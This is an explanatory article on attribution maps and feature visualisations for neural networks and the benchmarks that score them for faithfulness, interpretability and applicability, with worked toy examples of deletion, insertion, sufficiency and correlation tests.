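# Scoring visualisation methods for neural networks on faithfulness, interpretability and applicability

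## What attribution maps and feature visualisations show

Visualisation methods for neural networks turn part of a network's computation into a picture that a person can inspect. Researchers developed most of them for image classifiers, which score an image against each class on a fixed list. A classifier has millions of weights, and nobody can tell from them why one photograph got a high score for "fireboat". Benchmark suites compare the methods on faithfulness (whether the picture tracks the model's computation), interpretability (in practice, how concise the retained evidence is) and applicability (how widely and reproducibly a method runs, and how much computation it needs).

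An attribution map, also called a saliency map or heat map, scores each part of one input by how much it mattered to one output of the model. The parts may be pixels, patches of pixels or, in text, tokens (words or fragments of words). A feature visualisation is a synthetic image optimised to strongly activate a chosen unit of the network, which may be a single neuron, a channel or the output for a class.

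Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels to make both an attribution map and a feature visualisation. Their saliency map is specific to one photograph, whereas their class image is not based on any photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, likewise say that attribution concerns the response to an individual sample and feature visualisation concerns the general sensitivity of a unit. So someone who wants to know why an X-ray got the label "tumour" needs an attribution map, and someone who wants to know what channel 212 responds to needs a feature visualisation. In the terms of Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, an attribution map is a local explanation, as opposed to a global one that covers a model's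 complete decision logic.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution more exactly. Let F be the network, x an input made of n numbers, and x′ a baseline, which is an input that stands for the absence of evidence, such as a black image. An attribution is a list of n numbers, where the i-th is the contribution of xᵢ to the prediction F(x) relative to x′. The definition includes a baseline because a person who blames a cause has in mind what would have happened without it. Some methods below use an explicit baseline and others an implicit one. The definition doesn't specify what "contribution" means, and the families of methods differ mainly in how they define it.

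### Gradients and integrated gradients

If a class score S were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would measure its pixel's importance. A deep network's score is approximately a weighted sum near a given image I₀, with weights equal to the gradient w = ∂S/∂I at I₀. Simonyan and colleagues mapped the absolute value of w at each pixel, taking the largest across the colour channels. This takes a single backward pass through the network and requires the model's weights, or at least an interface that returns gradients.

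The gradient describes what a tiny change would do, and this can differ greatly from what the pixel has done. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The function climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the method gives no credit to the only variable there is, although that variable raised the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

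IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so it averages one half. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the correct value. In general, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. The method needs the same access to the model as plain gradients, but 20 to 300 gradient evaluations instead of one. For images with a black baseline, a black pixel has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and so gets zero attribution, however much the classifier relies on it.

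### Class activation maps and relevance propagation

Convolutional networks, the dominant image classifiers of the 2010s, pass an image through layers of filters, and each filter outputs a feature map, a coarse grid that records where its pattern occurs. The deeper layers respond to larger and more meaningful patterns, such as parts of objects, while still keeping track of position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, built their method on the last of these layers. It takes the gradient of the class score y with respect to every cell of feature map Aᵏ, averages it over the cells to get one weight αₖ per map, and then combines the maps:

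L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The ReLU keeps only the regions that raise the score for the class. On the VGG network the result is a 14 × 14 grid, which the software stretches to the size of the image, and this is why Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs. An earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), worked only for networks with an averaging layer directly before the output. Other networks had to be rebuilt and retrained. Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM on networks with that layout, and it works on other convolutional networks without changing them. The user needs the activations of a convolutional layer and the gradients with respect to them.

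Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treats the output score as a quantity to hand back through the network. Each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. The simplest rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₕ zₕⱼ) Rⱼ, with zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ

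where xᵢ is the activation of neuron i, wᵢⱼ is the weight from i to j, and h runs over all the inputs of j. A neuron with relevance 3 and two inputs that contributed 4 and 2 gives them 2 and 1. Nothing is lost on the way: as *What is relevant in a text document?* puts the principle, the relevances in every layer sum to the prediction score. The method needs every weight and activation, and a suitable rule for each type of layer.

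Sundararajan and colleagues object to this dependence on internals because the rules operate on a network's wiring, so two networks that compute the same function can get different relevance maps. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) make the milder claim that the standard rules keep the maps equal on particular families of architecture, while bespoke rules can break that equality. The objection is damaging if the map should describe the input-output function, but much less so if it should describe the particular computation that led to the output, since differently wired networks perform different computations.

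### Methods that remove parts of the input

A user who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs can still make an attribution map by removing parts of the input. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covered portions of an image and observed how the classifier's output changed. This method, called occlusion, gives each patch an attribution of f(x) − f(x without the patch), where f is the classifier's output and x is the image. Sliding the cover across the image fills in the map.

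Occlusion tests one patch at a time against an otherwise complete image. Petsiuk and colleagues, in *RISE* (2018), remove many at once. Their procedure draws a small grid, switches each cell off at random, enlarges the grid to image size and shifts it by a random amount. It repeats this for a large number of masks and runs the model on each masked image. The score of pixel i is

aᵢ = (mean of f(x ⊙ m) × mᵢ) / (mean of mᵢ)

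where m is a mask, mᵢ its value at pixel i, and ⊙ multiplies image and mask pixel by pixel. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) offers a plain reading: apart from the blurring at the edges of the enlarged cells, aᵢ is the model's average prediction over the masks that leave pixel i visible.

LIME also runs the model f on randomly masked copies of the input, but then fits a linear function g of the mask m to the outputs. It chooses g to minimise Σ π(m)(f(xₘ) − g(m))² + Ω(g), where xₘ is the masked input, π gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and Ω penalises complicated functions. The coefficients of g are the attributions.

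SHAP uses Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in the model's output when i is added, taken over all orders in which the features could be added one at a time. Each change is v(S with i) − v(S), where S is the set of features added before i and v(S) is the output when only S is present. An exact calculation needs every subset of the features, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. KernelSHAP, the usual approximation for arbitrary models, runs a regression like LIME's with a particular choice of π, and would recover the Shapley values exactly if it used all the masks.

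None of these methods needs weights or gradients, but they all need a fill value to replace the removed part of the input. The network may react to the fill itself, such as a grey square or a blurred region.

### Attention-based maps

A transformer splits an image into patches or a text into tokens, and each layer updates every token with information from the others. The attention weights, which set how much each token contributes to an update, make a poor attribution map on their own, although they look like a ready-made one. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which quite different attention weights led to identical or nearly identical predictions, so the prediction does not determine the weights.

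Attention rollout accounts for depth by treating each layer's attention matrix A as a table of transition probabilities and multiplying the tables together, as the product of (A + I)/2 over all layers. The identity matrix I represents the part of each token that passes through a layer unchanged. The user needs the attention matrices of every layer but no gradients. The product does not include a class score, so rollout gives the same map for "cat" as for "dog". Relevance propagation for transformers starts from a class score and carries it back through both the attention and the feed-forward layers, but it requires the fuller access described above.

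### Activation maximisation

Feature visualisations come from running an optimisation on the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues searched for the image I that maximises

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S is the score of the chosen class and the second term keeps the pixel values from growing without limit. The procedure starts from a blank image, keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels step by step along the gradient. They used the raw score and not the class probability, because a probability can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall. Any internal unit can take the place of S. Later versions add further terms that favour natural-looking images. The user needs gradients of the unit with respect to the input, but no data.

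A feature visualisation, an image made to excite a unit as strongly as possible, need not resemble anything that excites the unit in practice. Geirhos and colleagues showed this by adding a small circuit to a standard network, Inception-V1. The circuit detects whether the input is a natural image or a synthetic one and switches the unit's behaviour accordingly. They could then assign the last layer's visualisations to the wrong units at will, while accuracy on the ImageNet test images fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Such tampering requires control of the model, and they present it as a proof of concept. More worryingly, they also found that in ordinary networks, feature visualisations travel through the layers largely along different paths from natural images.

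### Why there is no answer key

An attribution map can't be scored the way a classifier's predicted label can, because there is no correct map to compare it with, and human judgement cannot supply one. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a set of X-rays in which every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A network trained on these images would learn to detect the cross. A map that highlights the cross would correctly show what the network detects, but a doctor would mark it as wrong.

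Experiments on the model do not settle the matter directly either. If a tester deletes the pixels that a map ranks highest and the class score falls, the pixels may have mattered, or the score may have fallen because the network was not trained on images with such holes. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they could think of separated artefacts of altering the data from faults in the model or the attribution method, so they turned to axioms.

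Domeniconi and colleagues use artificial data to avoid part of the difficulty. They placed six kinds of geometric shape on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books, using the same pool of backgrounds for every class so that only the shape could indicate the class. Their networks reached about 99% accuracy, and they take the pixels of the shape as the true map. This is a reasonable assumption about where the evidence lies, but it does not establish how much each pixel counted, since a network might recognise a triangle by its corners alone. It also does not carry over to photographs, where the background may be informative.

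A deeper problem is that attributions depend on the baseline and the method, even when the function is fully known. Sarpong and Commey use f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). Integrated gradients gives each variable 1/2 with baseline (0, 0), but gives the first variable 0 and the second 1 with baseline (1, 0). Both results are correct, but each compares the input with a different baseline. Methods can also disagree on the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the first variable, while a Shapley-type method gives each variable 1/2, and they concede that a preference between the two is somewhat subjective. On real models the disagreement is large. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four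 tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Faithfulness therefore has to be scored indirectly, with tests for consequences that a good map should have. Each test uses its own definition of "mattered".

### A toy model with four patches

A small example makes such tests easy to follow by hand. An image has four patches, a, b, c and d. Each variable is 1 if its patch is present and 0 if the tester has removed it. The class score is

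0.1 + 0.6 max(a, b) + 0.3c

The complete image scores 1.0 and the empty one 0.1. Patches a and b are redundant, because either one adds 0.6 and the second then adds nothing. For example, a photograph might show two identical wheels when one is enough for "car". Patch c adds 0.3 independently, and d has no effect. Three of the ideas above each give different attributions for this image.

| Procedure | a | b | c | d |
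|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the patch from the complete image and record the drop (occlusion) | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Add the patch to the empty image and record the rise | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Occlusion gives a and b a score of zero, the same as the irrelevant d, because removing either one alone doesn't change the output. The Shapley value splits the shared 0.6 equally between a and b, which leaves three inputs tied.

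Two maps of this image both rank the irrelevant patch, d, last and differ only in the order of b and c. Map 1 ranks the patches a, c, b, d, and Map 2 ranks them a, b, c, d. Repeatedly choosing the patch that adds most to those already chosen gives Map 1, because once a is chosen, c adds 0.3 and b adds nothing. Map 2 follows the second row of the table, with the tie between a and b broken alphabetically, and ranks b high because b alone would do as well as a.

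## The three criteria and how benchmark suites divide them

The choice between Map 1 and Map 2 depends on the criterion. Map 1 is better for recovering the full score from as few patches as possible, because its top two patches, a and c, give 1.0, while a and b give only 0.7. Someone who wants to know the score each patch can give by itself will prefer Map 2.

In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) found 362 publications that introduced an automatic measure of explanation quality or a variant of one, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. Faithfulness, interpretability and applicability cover most of them. No benchmark suite appears to use exactly these three names, so the grouping cannot be attributed to a particular source. Suites that assess the same qualities name and divide them differently.

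### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects the computation that produced the model's output. It is a matter of degree because every map leaves out most of the computation. Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022) remark in *Saliency Cards* that a complete account would be something like a printout of the model's weights.

This definition does not tell a tester what to check. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) has a stricter one, in which an attribution is faithful only relative to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance ξ. It sets two conditions:

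- **Agreement.** The attribution scores predict the observed effects of the interventions to within ξ.
- **Validity.** The model's training covered inputs altered in this way.

The four-patch image shows how much faithfulness depends on the choice of interventions. Suppose the interventions are all the ways of removing patches from the complete image, and a map predicts the drop in the class score by adding up its values for the removed patches. The Shapley values correctly predict a drop of 0.6 when a and b are both removed, but they predict 0.3 when only a is removed, and the actual drop is zero. The occlusion scores are correct for every single patch but predict no drop when a and b are both removed, so their largest error is 0.6, against 0.3 for the Shapley values. No additive map can have a largest error below 0.2, which is reached by scoring a and b at 0.2 each, because their scores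 would have to be close to zero to fit the single removals and add up to about 0.6 to fit the joint one. With ξ = 0.3, the Shapley values are faithful and the occlusion scores are not. With ξ = 0.1, no additive map is faithful. If the interventions include only single removals, the occlusion scores have no error.

Ordinary image classifiers fail the validity condition when the intervention removes patches, so under this definition no removal test could show that their maps are faithful. Most of the suites below still run removal tests on ordinary classifiers.

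Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. The map that highlights the cross on the X-ray is faithful but implausible to a doctor. A plausible but unfaithful map is more dangerous because it adds to people's trust in a flawed classifier. In a possible case from Dembinsky and colleagues, a map highlights the bird in a photograph labelled "bird", but the classifier may have relied on the background.

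Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency-Bench*, scored both properties on eight image datasets. For faithfulness they added the highest-ranked pixels to a blank image step by step and recorded the probability of the class. For plausibility, which they call alignment, they compared each map with a region that a person had marked as the evidence. One of their alignment measures, mean intersection over union, turns the map into a set of highlighted pixels B by applying a threshold, and compares it with the marked region A:

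mIoU = average over images of |B ∩ A| / |B ∪ A|

The other, the Pointing Game, is the share of images in which the highest-scoring pixel of the map lies inside the marked region.

The measures can rank methods very differently. On photographs that a ResNet-18 network classified as showing a man or a woman, integrated gradients had the best mIoU of the six methods (0.344) but the worst faithfulness score (0.363). It also came last in the Pointing Game (0.214), so even the two alignment measures ranked it differently. Grad-CAM had an mIoU of only 0.130 but a faithfulness score of 0.688. RISE did well on both (0.342 and 0.845), so a map can be plausible and faithful at once. For ResNet-18, the correlation between mIoU and the faithfulness score was positive for every method, but it ranged from 0.26 to 0.72, which is too loose for one measure to replace the other.

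In three of the eight datasets, the marked regions are outlines of the foreground object, which Zhang and colleagues use as a proxy for a human explanation. If a classifier uses the background, a faithful map of it will score badly against such an outline. Boggust and colleagues therefore recommend comparing maps with human annotations only when the tester knows that the model relies on the annotated features.

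### Conciseness and human understanding

In ordinary use, an explanation is interpretable if a person can understand it. *M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for the alignment between an explanation and human understanding, and suggests measuring it with human labels such as object outlines. In this sense, interpretability is a kind of plausibility. Many suites instead score interpretability as the conciseness of the retained evidence, under headings such as complexity, parsimony, compactness or minimality.

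Boggust and colleagues define minimality by how many unnecessary features receive a significant value in the map. Plain gradients do badly because they spread importance over many pixels, which makes the map noisy. The XRAI method does better because it assigns importance to whole regions. Minimality suits benchmarks because a program can calculate it from the map, or from the map and the model, without human participants.

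But a shorter explanation is not always easier to understand, or more useful once understood. Boggust and colleagues interviewed nine people, eight of whom had used attribution methods. A computational biologist wanted concise maps because the inputs were long sequences of amino acids, and colleagues would otherwise have had to examine hundreds of features. A developer of attribution methods, who inspected a few inputs by hand, wanted less concise maps. The developer worried that a minimal map might show only what the prediction needed and hide other features the model relied on. This happens in the four-patch image, where patches a and c are enough to preserve the full score. A map that keeps only those two is very concise, but it doesn't show that b could have replaced a.

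The preference also depends on input size. For a sequence of nine amino acids, a complete map is short enough to read.

How well a reader understands a visualisation depends on what they already believe about the model. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore describe automatic scores for conciseness and plausibility as useful proxies that cannot replace human assessment. A conciseness score is better read as a measure of how much evidence a visualisation shows than of how well people understand it.

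### Applicability, accuracy and popularity

Applicability covers how many architectures a method runs on, how much computation it needs, and whether it gives the same output when repeated. Boggust and colleagues list these as separate attributes (model agnosticism, computational efficiency and determinism) and add hyperparameter dependence, or how much the result varies with settings the user must choose.

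Each of these can rule out a method for a particular user. The computational biologist worked with proprietary models on a website that returned only predictions, and so could not use any method that needed gradients or weights. A machine-learning researcher who worked only with convolutional networks did not need a model-agnostic method, but did need one that takes little computation, because the work involved computing a map for every input in a dataset. The radiologist among the interviewees was uncomfortable with methods whose maps change from one run to the next, and also worried about default settings. With the usual black baseline, integrated gradients gives black pixels zero attribution, so it could miss a fracture, which may appear black in an X-ray, without reporting an error.

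Applicability does not measure the accuracy of either the model or the map. An algorithm that returned the same grey square for every input would run on any architecture, need almost no computation and reproduce its output exactly. Li and colleagues included a constant map of this kind as a baseline. On a ResNet-50 network, it scored 0.072 for locating artificial patches that the network had learned to use, while the three real methods in the comparison all scored at least 0.998.

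Popularity is also a poor guide. All eight experienced interviewees had chosen methods because they were popular in earlier work, and two also because they were easy to implement. They rarely considered how the algorithms differed and were often unsure whether their choice suited the task. The study can't establish how common this is, because it had only nine interviews and some participants came from the interviewers' own professional network. Still, it shows that a method's wide use need not mean that anyone checked where it works. Grad-CAM, for example, is among the best-known methods but requires a convolutional network.

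Benchmarks have few standard measures of applicability. *Unifying VXAI* lists 41 groups of metrics, including one for execution time that covers 34 publications, but none for portability across models. Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that portability is a descriptive property of a method, not something to measure on individual explanations. A benchmark can still count the architectures on which a method runs, but the count depends on which architectures the benchmark's designers included.

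### How the suites divide the ground

Quantus, a software toolkit by Hedström and colleagues, groups 27 measures into six categories. Nauta and colleagues proposed the Co-12 properties, twelve qualities whose names all begin with "co". VXAI, the framework in the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, has seven qualities. M4 and Saliency-Bench are narrower, because they are experiments with particular models and data. The ten attributes in Boggust and colleagues' template for documenting methods come closest to the three criteria used here, although the template is not a benchmark.

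The table places each scheme's headings under the criterion they match most closely. The placement is approximate because the schemes were not designed to fit these columns.

| Scheme | Faithfulness | Interpretability (conciseness) | Applicability | Elsewhere or ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantus | Faithfulness | Complexity | – | Robustness, localisation, randomisation, axiomatic |
| M4, by Li and colleagues | Faithfulness (five measures) | – | – | – |
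| Saliency-Bench, by Zhang and colleagues | Faithfulness | – | – | Alignment |
| Co-12 | Correctness, output-completeness | Compactness, covariate complexity | Consistency | Continuity, contrastivity, composition, confidence, context, coherence, controllability |
| VXAI, by Dembinsky and colleagues | Fidelity | Parsimony | Efficiency, consistency, coverage | Plausibility, continuity |
| Saliency cards, by Boggust and colleagues | Input, label and model sensitivity | Minimality | Determinism, model agnosticism, computational efficiency, hyperparameter dependence | Semantic directness, perceptual correspondence |

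In VXAI, coverage means that the method provides an explanation for every prediction, consistency means that repeated runs agree, and continuity means that similar inputs get similar explanations. In the saliency cards, semantic directness is how simple it is to say what the map represents, and perceptual correspondence is whether the features that look important in the picture are the ones with high scores.

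Faithfulness is the only criterion with an entry in every row, and it is also the most common in the literature. Of the 41 groups of measures in VXAI, 18 address fidelity directly, 12 address plausibility, and one addresses efficiency. Smaller suites have the same emphasis. For example, *SVEA* (2021), a benchmark that needs little memory or computation, pairs faithfulness with understandability.

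Measures that share the name "faithfulness" can differ considerably, as M4 shows. M4 tests six attribution methods on nine image classifiers and five text classifiers, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs and a collection of film reviews. It groups its faithfulness measures by the kind of ground truth they use. Some use none and only alter the input. One averages the maps for many models and treats the result as a provisional ground truth. Another requires models trained on images with painted patches that determine the label, so that the tester knows where the evidence is.

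These measures rank methods differently, which suggests that they don't all measure the same property. Li and colleagues found that the average-map measure had a correlation of 0.58 with a measure that compares deleting the highest-ranked parts first with deleting the lowest-ranked parts first, but practically zero correlation with a measure that only deletes the highest-ranked parts first. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored best on three of the five measures, integrated gradients on one, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, on one. So when a suite reports a single measure of faithfulness, as Saliency-Bench does, another measure might rank the methods differently.

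Boggust and colleagues take such conflicts as a reason to break up faithfulness, which they argue is too broad a goal. They replace it with sensitivity to changes in the input, the target label and the model. One developer they interviewed had expected every method to be faithful but, after going through the attributes, wanted label and model sensitivity and did not care about input sensitivity. Dembinsky and colleagues, by contrast, advise anyone in doubt to treat fidelity as the most critical property, and Li and colleagues call faithfulness a prerequisite for interpretability. A user who never alters inputs can reasonably ignore how a map responds to alterations. This is a judgement about which part of faithfulness the task needs, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks.

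These schemes were built mainly around attribution maps and similar explanations of predictions. Feature visualisation is not among the five types of explanation in VXAI. *IntActEval* (2025) proposes a faithfulness score for it based on the network's activations, and reports that the field has no standard framework for such evaluations. The schemes' definitions still apply in principle. For example, a feature visualisation is faithful if it shows what causes the unit to activate. But tests that delete pixels from a photograph can't be used, because feature visualisation has no input photograph.

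### Properties that fit the three criteria badly

Robustness is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly and the prediction does not. It differs from reproducibility, which concerns repeated runs on the same input. The plain gradient is reproducible, yet for the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) it is 1 at x = 0.99 and 0 at x = 1.01, although the output only moves from 0.99 to 1. The gradient gives the correct slope at both points, but a robustness score would penalise it for the bend in the function, so robustness can conflict with faithfulness. Quantus and the LATEC benchmark by Klein and colleagues give robustness its own category, while Boggust and colleagues count a map's response to harmless noise as part of input sensitivity.

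Localisation is the overlap between a map and a region of the image. It measures plausibility if a person drew the region, but faithfulness if an experimenter painted a patch into the image and trained the network to depend on it, as in M4. A suite's localisation category can therefore contain measures of both.

Another property is class discrimination, which is whether the map changes with the class being explained. The biologist needed it to compare which features of an antibody mattered for binding to several different molecules. *Towards a Reliable Evaluation of Local Interpretation Methods* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2021) treats it as one of three dimensions, alongside accuracy and persuasibility. It fits best under faithfulness, because a classifier's scores for "cat" and "dog" come from partly different computations. However, many faithfulness tests can fail to detect that a method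 lacks it. Attention rollout produces a single map for all classes, and that map may do well in a deletion test for "cat" on a photograph that contains only a cat. The fault appears only when the tester also tests the map for "dog" on a photograph that contains both animals.

Usefulness for a task is not one of the three criteria. Measuring it requires studies in which people do the task with and without the explanation, and Dembinsky and colleagues regard such studies as the gold standard for whether explanations help. Usefulness also varies between tasks that look alike. Two of the researchers Boggust and colleagues interviewed used maps to analyse model behaviour. One regularly altered image backgrounds and needed a method that ignored changes that did not affect the model. The other worked only with unaltered data and did not consider that property important, so the two would have chosen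 different methods from the same benchmark results.

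## How faithfulness is tested

A faithfulness test changes the input or the network and checks whether the result matches what the map implies. Most tests remove the parts of the input that the map ranks highest or lowest. Others retrain the network on altered images, scramble its weights, or rebuild it so that some parts of the image cannot affect the output. Every test relies on an assumption about the effect of its change, and the score can mislead when that assumption is wrong.

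### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion test removes the parts of an image one after another, starting with the part that the map ranks highest, and runs the model after each removal. The class scores form a curve. If the map is faithful the curve should fall early, so a small area under it is good. The insertion test adds the parts to an empty image in the same order, and here a large area is good because the score should rise early. With n equal steps and scores f₀, f₁, …, fₙ, the trapezoid rule gives the area as

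AUC = (1/n) Σₖ (fₖ₋₁ + fₖ)/2, for k = 1 to n

*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) traces these measures to Samek and colleagues, who used the area over the deletion curve in 2016, and to *RISE*, which used the area under both the deletion and insertion curves.

The four-patch image shows how the two tests can conflict. Map 1 ranks the patches a, c, b, d, and Map 2 ranks them a, b, c, d. The table gives the class score after each step.

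| Patches deleted or inserted | Map 1, deletion | Map 2, deletion | Map 1, insertion | Map 2, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Area | 0.5875 | 0.5125 | 0.8125 | 0.7375 |

For Map 1, the deletion trapezoids have average heights of 1.0, 0.85, 0.4 and 0.1 and are each 0.25 wide, so the total area is 0.5875. Map 2 does better on the deletion test, where a smaller area is better, and Map 1 does better on the insertion test, where a larger area is better. The results differ because a and b are redundant. Deleting a alone leaves the score at 1.0 because b is still there, so the quickest way to lower the score is to delete b next, as Map 2 does. In the insertion test, b adds nothing once a is present, so Map 1 does better by adding c next. If a and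 b each added 0.3 independently, the two maps would tie on both tests.

Something similar happens on real images. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that deletion favours maps that pick out important regions sharply, while insertion favours more spread-out maps because they bring in useful secondary evidence early. This is its explanation for why RISE does best on insertion and the paper's own method does best on deletion. It argues that deletion is the better test because it starts from the real image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary one. That is true of the first few steps, but by the last steps of a deletion test the image is as empty as the one insertion starts from.

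The tests also depend on the fill value. *RISE* uses a constant colour for deletion and a blurred copy of the image for insertion. If insertion started from a plain canvas, the sharp edges of an oval region might make it look like a balloon to the classifier. Starting from a blurred image reduces this problem. Blur works badly for deletion because a good classifier can often guess the missing detail of a small blurred region from its surroundings. These choices are sensible, but deletion and insertion scores from the same benchmark may therefore differ because of the fill value as well as the direction of the test.

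The main assumption is that the score falls because the network has lost evidence, not because the covered images differ from those it was trained on. Hama and colleagues mention an example from RISE in which covering about 4% of the pixels, in the order given by its map, changed the classification. That difference from the training images may have contributed to the change.

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) give an example of this failure in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*. They deleted pixels from a photograph of a linnet, following each of three maps in turn, one of which consisted of random numbers. With each map, the network's confidence fell by more than 0.9 by the time the top 30% of pixels were gone, then hardly changed. All three maps therefore got high scores, although the random one contained no information about the network.

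A method can also be designed to score well on the test. Zhang and Mcmillan (2025), in *Toward Faithfulness-guided Ensemble Interpretation of Neural Network*, use the preservation test, which removes the lowest-ranked pixels first and gives a map a better score if the class score stays high. With the same fill value, this test produces the same images as insertion in reverse order, so it gives the same area. Their attribution method optimises a smooth approximation of the preservation score. They warn that this can find masks that excite the hidden layers with patterns unrelated to the original image, and they limit the gradients in those layers to prevent it. Even with that safeguard, a good preservation score is weaker evidence of faithfulness for a method that optimised it than for one that did not.

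### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

A curve combines the results for every amount of evidence. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness instead concern one chosen set E of input parts, such as the top fifth of the words in a text:

sufficiency = f(x) − f(E alone)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without E)

E scores well when its sufficiency value is low, meaning that E alone nearly preserves the output, and its comprehensiveness value is high, meaning that the rest of the input cannot replace E. DeYoung and colleagues popularised both measures with ERASER, a benchmark for text models.

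If E is the top two patches of the four-patch image, Map 1 selects a and c. Its sufficiency is 0, which is perfect, but its comprehensiveness is only 0.3 because removing a and c leaves b, which keeps the score at 0.7. Map 2 selects a and b, with a sufficiency of 0.3 and a comprehensiveness of 0.6. Map 1 is therefore better on sufficiency and Map 2 on comprehensiveness, the same split as before. These numbers can be read off the second step of the curves.

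Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both assume that the model behaves normally on fragments of an input, which is doubtful for a few words taken out of their sentence. Large sets also score better on both measures. If E is the whole input, sufficiency is 0 and comprehensiveness is as high as it can be. A comparison is therefore only fair between sets of the same size or between averages over the same range of sizes.

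Wu and colleagues use the name "comprehensiveness" for a test that removes the least important pixels and counts a lower value as better. Under the definitions above, this test measures sufficiency, because it checks whether the remaining pixels are enough.

### Correlation between attributions and output changes

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the attributions. A map that scores two patches at 0.9 and 0.1 gets the same result as one that scores them at 0.51 and 0.49. Correlation tests use the values too. The tester removes many random sets S of features and calculates

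corr over S of ( Σ aᵢ for i in S , f(x) − f(x without S) )

where aᵢ is the attribution of feature i. A correlation of 1 means that the summed attributions track the drops in output perfectly, up to a change of scale. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, credit Bhatt and colleagues and Yeh and colleagues with tests of this type.

Adding up attributions assumes that the effects of features add up, and the result can depend heavily on how many features the tester removes at a time. In the four-patch image, the occlusion scores for a, b, c and d are 0, 0, 0.3 and 0, and the Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0. If S is always a single patch, the correlation with the drops is 1 for the occlusion scores and 0.33 for the Shapley values. If S runs over all six pairs of patches, the correlations are 0.24 and 0.73. The ranking changes because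 removing a and b together lowers the output by 0.6, while removing either one alone has no effect. Wu and colleagues make a related criticism of Sensitivity-n, a property that compares summed attributions with output changes for sets of n features. They say it relies on an assumption of linearity suited to simple networks.

### SaCo for vision transformers

Wu and colleagues designed the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo) to use the size of attributions without removing pixels cumulatively. In a deletion test, the lowest-ranked pixels go only after everything else has gone, so their own effect never shows. SaCo sorts the pixels by attribution, divides them into K equal groups G₁ to G_K, and replaces one group at a time with the average value of the image. Let s(G) be the sum of the attributions in a group and Δ(G) the drop in the predicted class's probability when only that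 group is missing. For every pair of groups, the one with more attribution should cause at least as large a drop:

F = Σ cᵢⱼ (s(Gᵢ) − s(Gⱼ)) / Σ (s(Gᵢ) − s(Gⱼ)), over all pairs i < j

Here cᵢⱼ is +1 if Δ(Gᵢ) ≥ Δ(Gⱼ) and −1 if not. The result lies between −1 and 1. A wrongly ordered pair lowers the result more if the map gives the two groups very different values. Multiplying the whole map by a constant does not change the result.

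A random map has an expected SaCo score of zero, because about half of its pairs will be in the right order. Wu and colleagues confirmed this with three vision transformers (transformers that classify images) on three datasets, so zero is a meaningful reference point. On the older cumulative tests, random maps did about as well as some established methods and sometimes better. The SaCo result for random maps follows from the formula, so it does not show that SaCo ranks the better methods correctly.

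SaCo has also been used to test what makes attention-based maps faithful. On ImageNet, the attention weights of the last layer scored 0.18. Combining the weights of all layers raised the score to 0.25, adding gradients to the last layer's weights raised it to 0.38, and doing both raised it to 0.46. Gradients probably help so much because they tie the map to one class.

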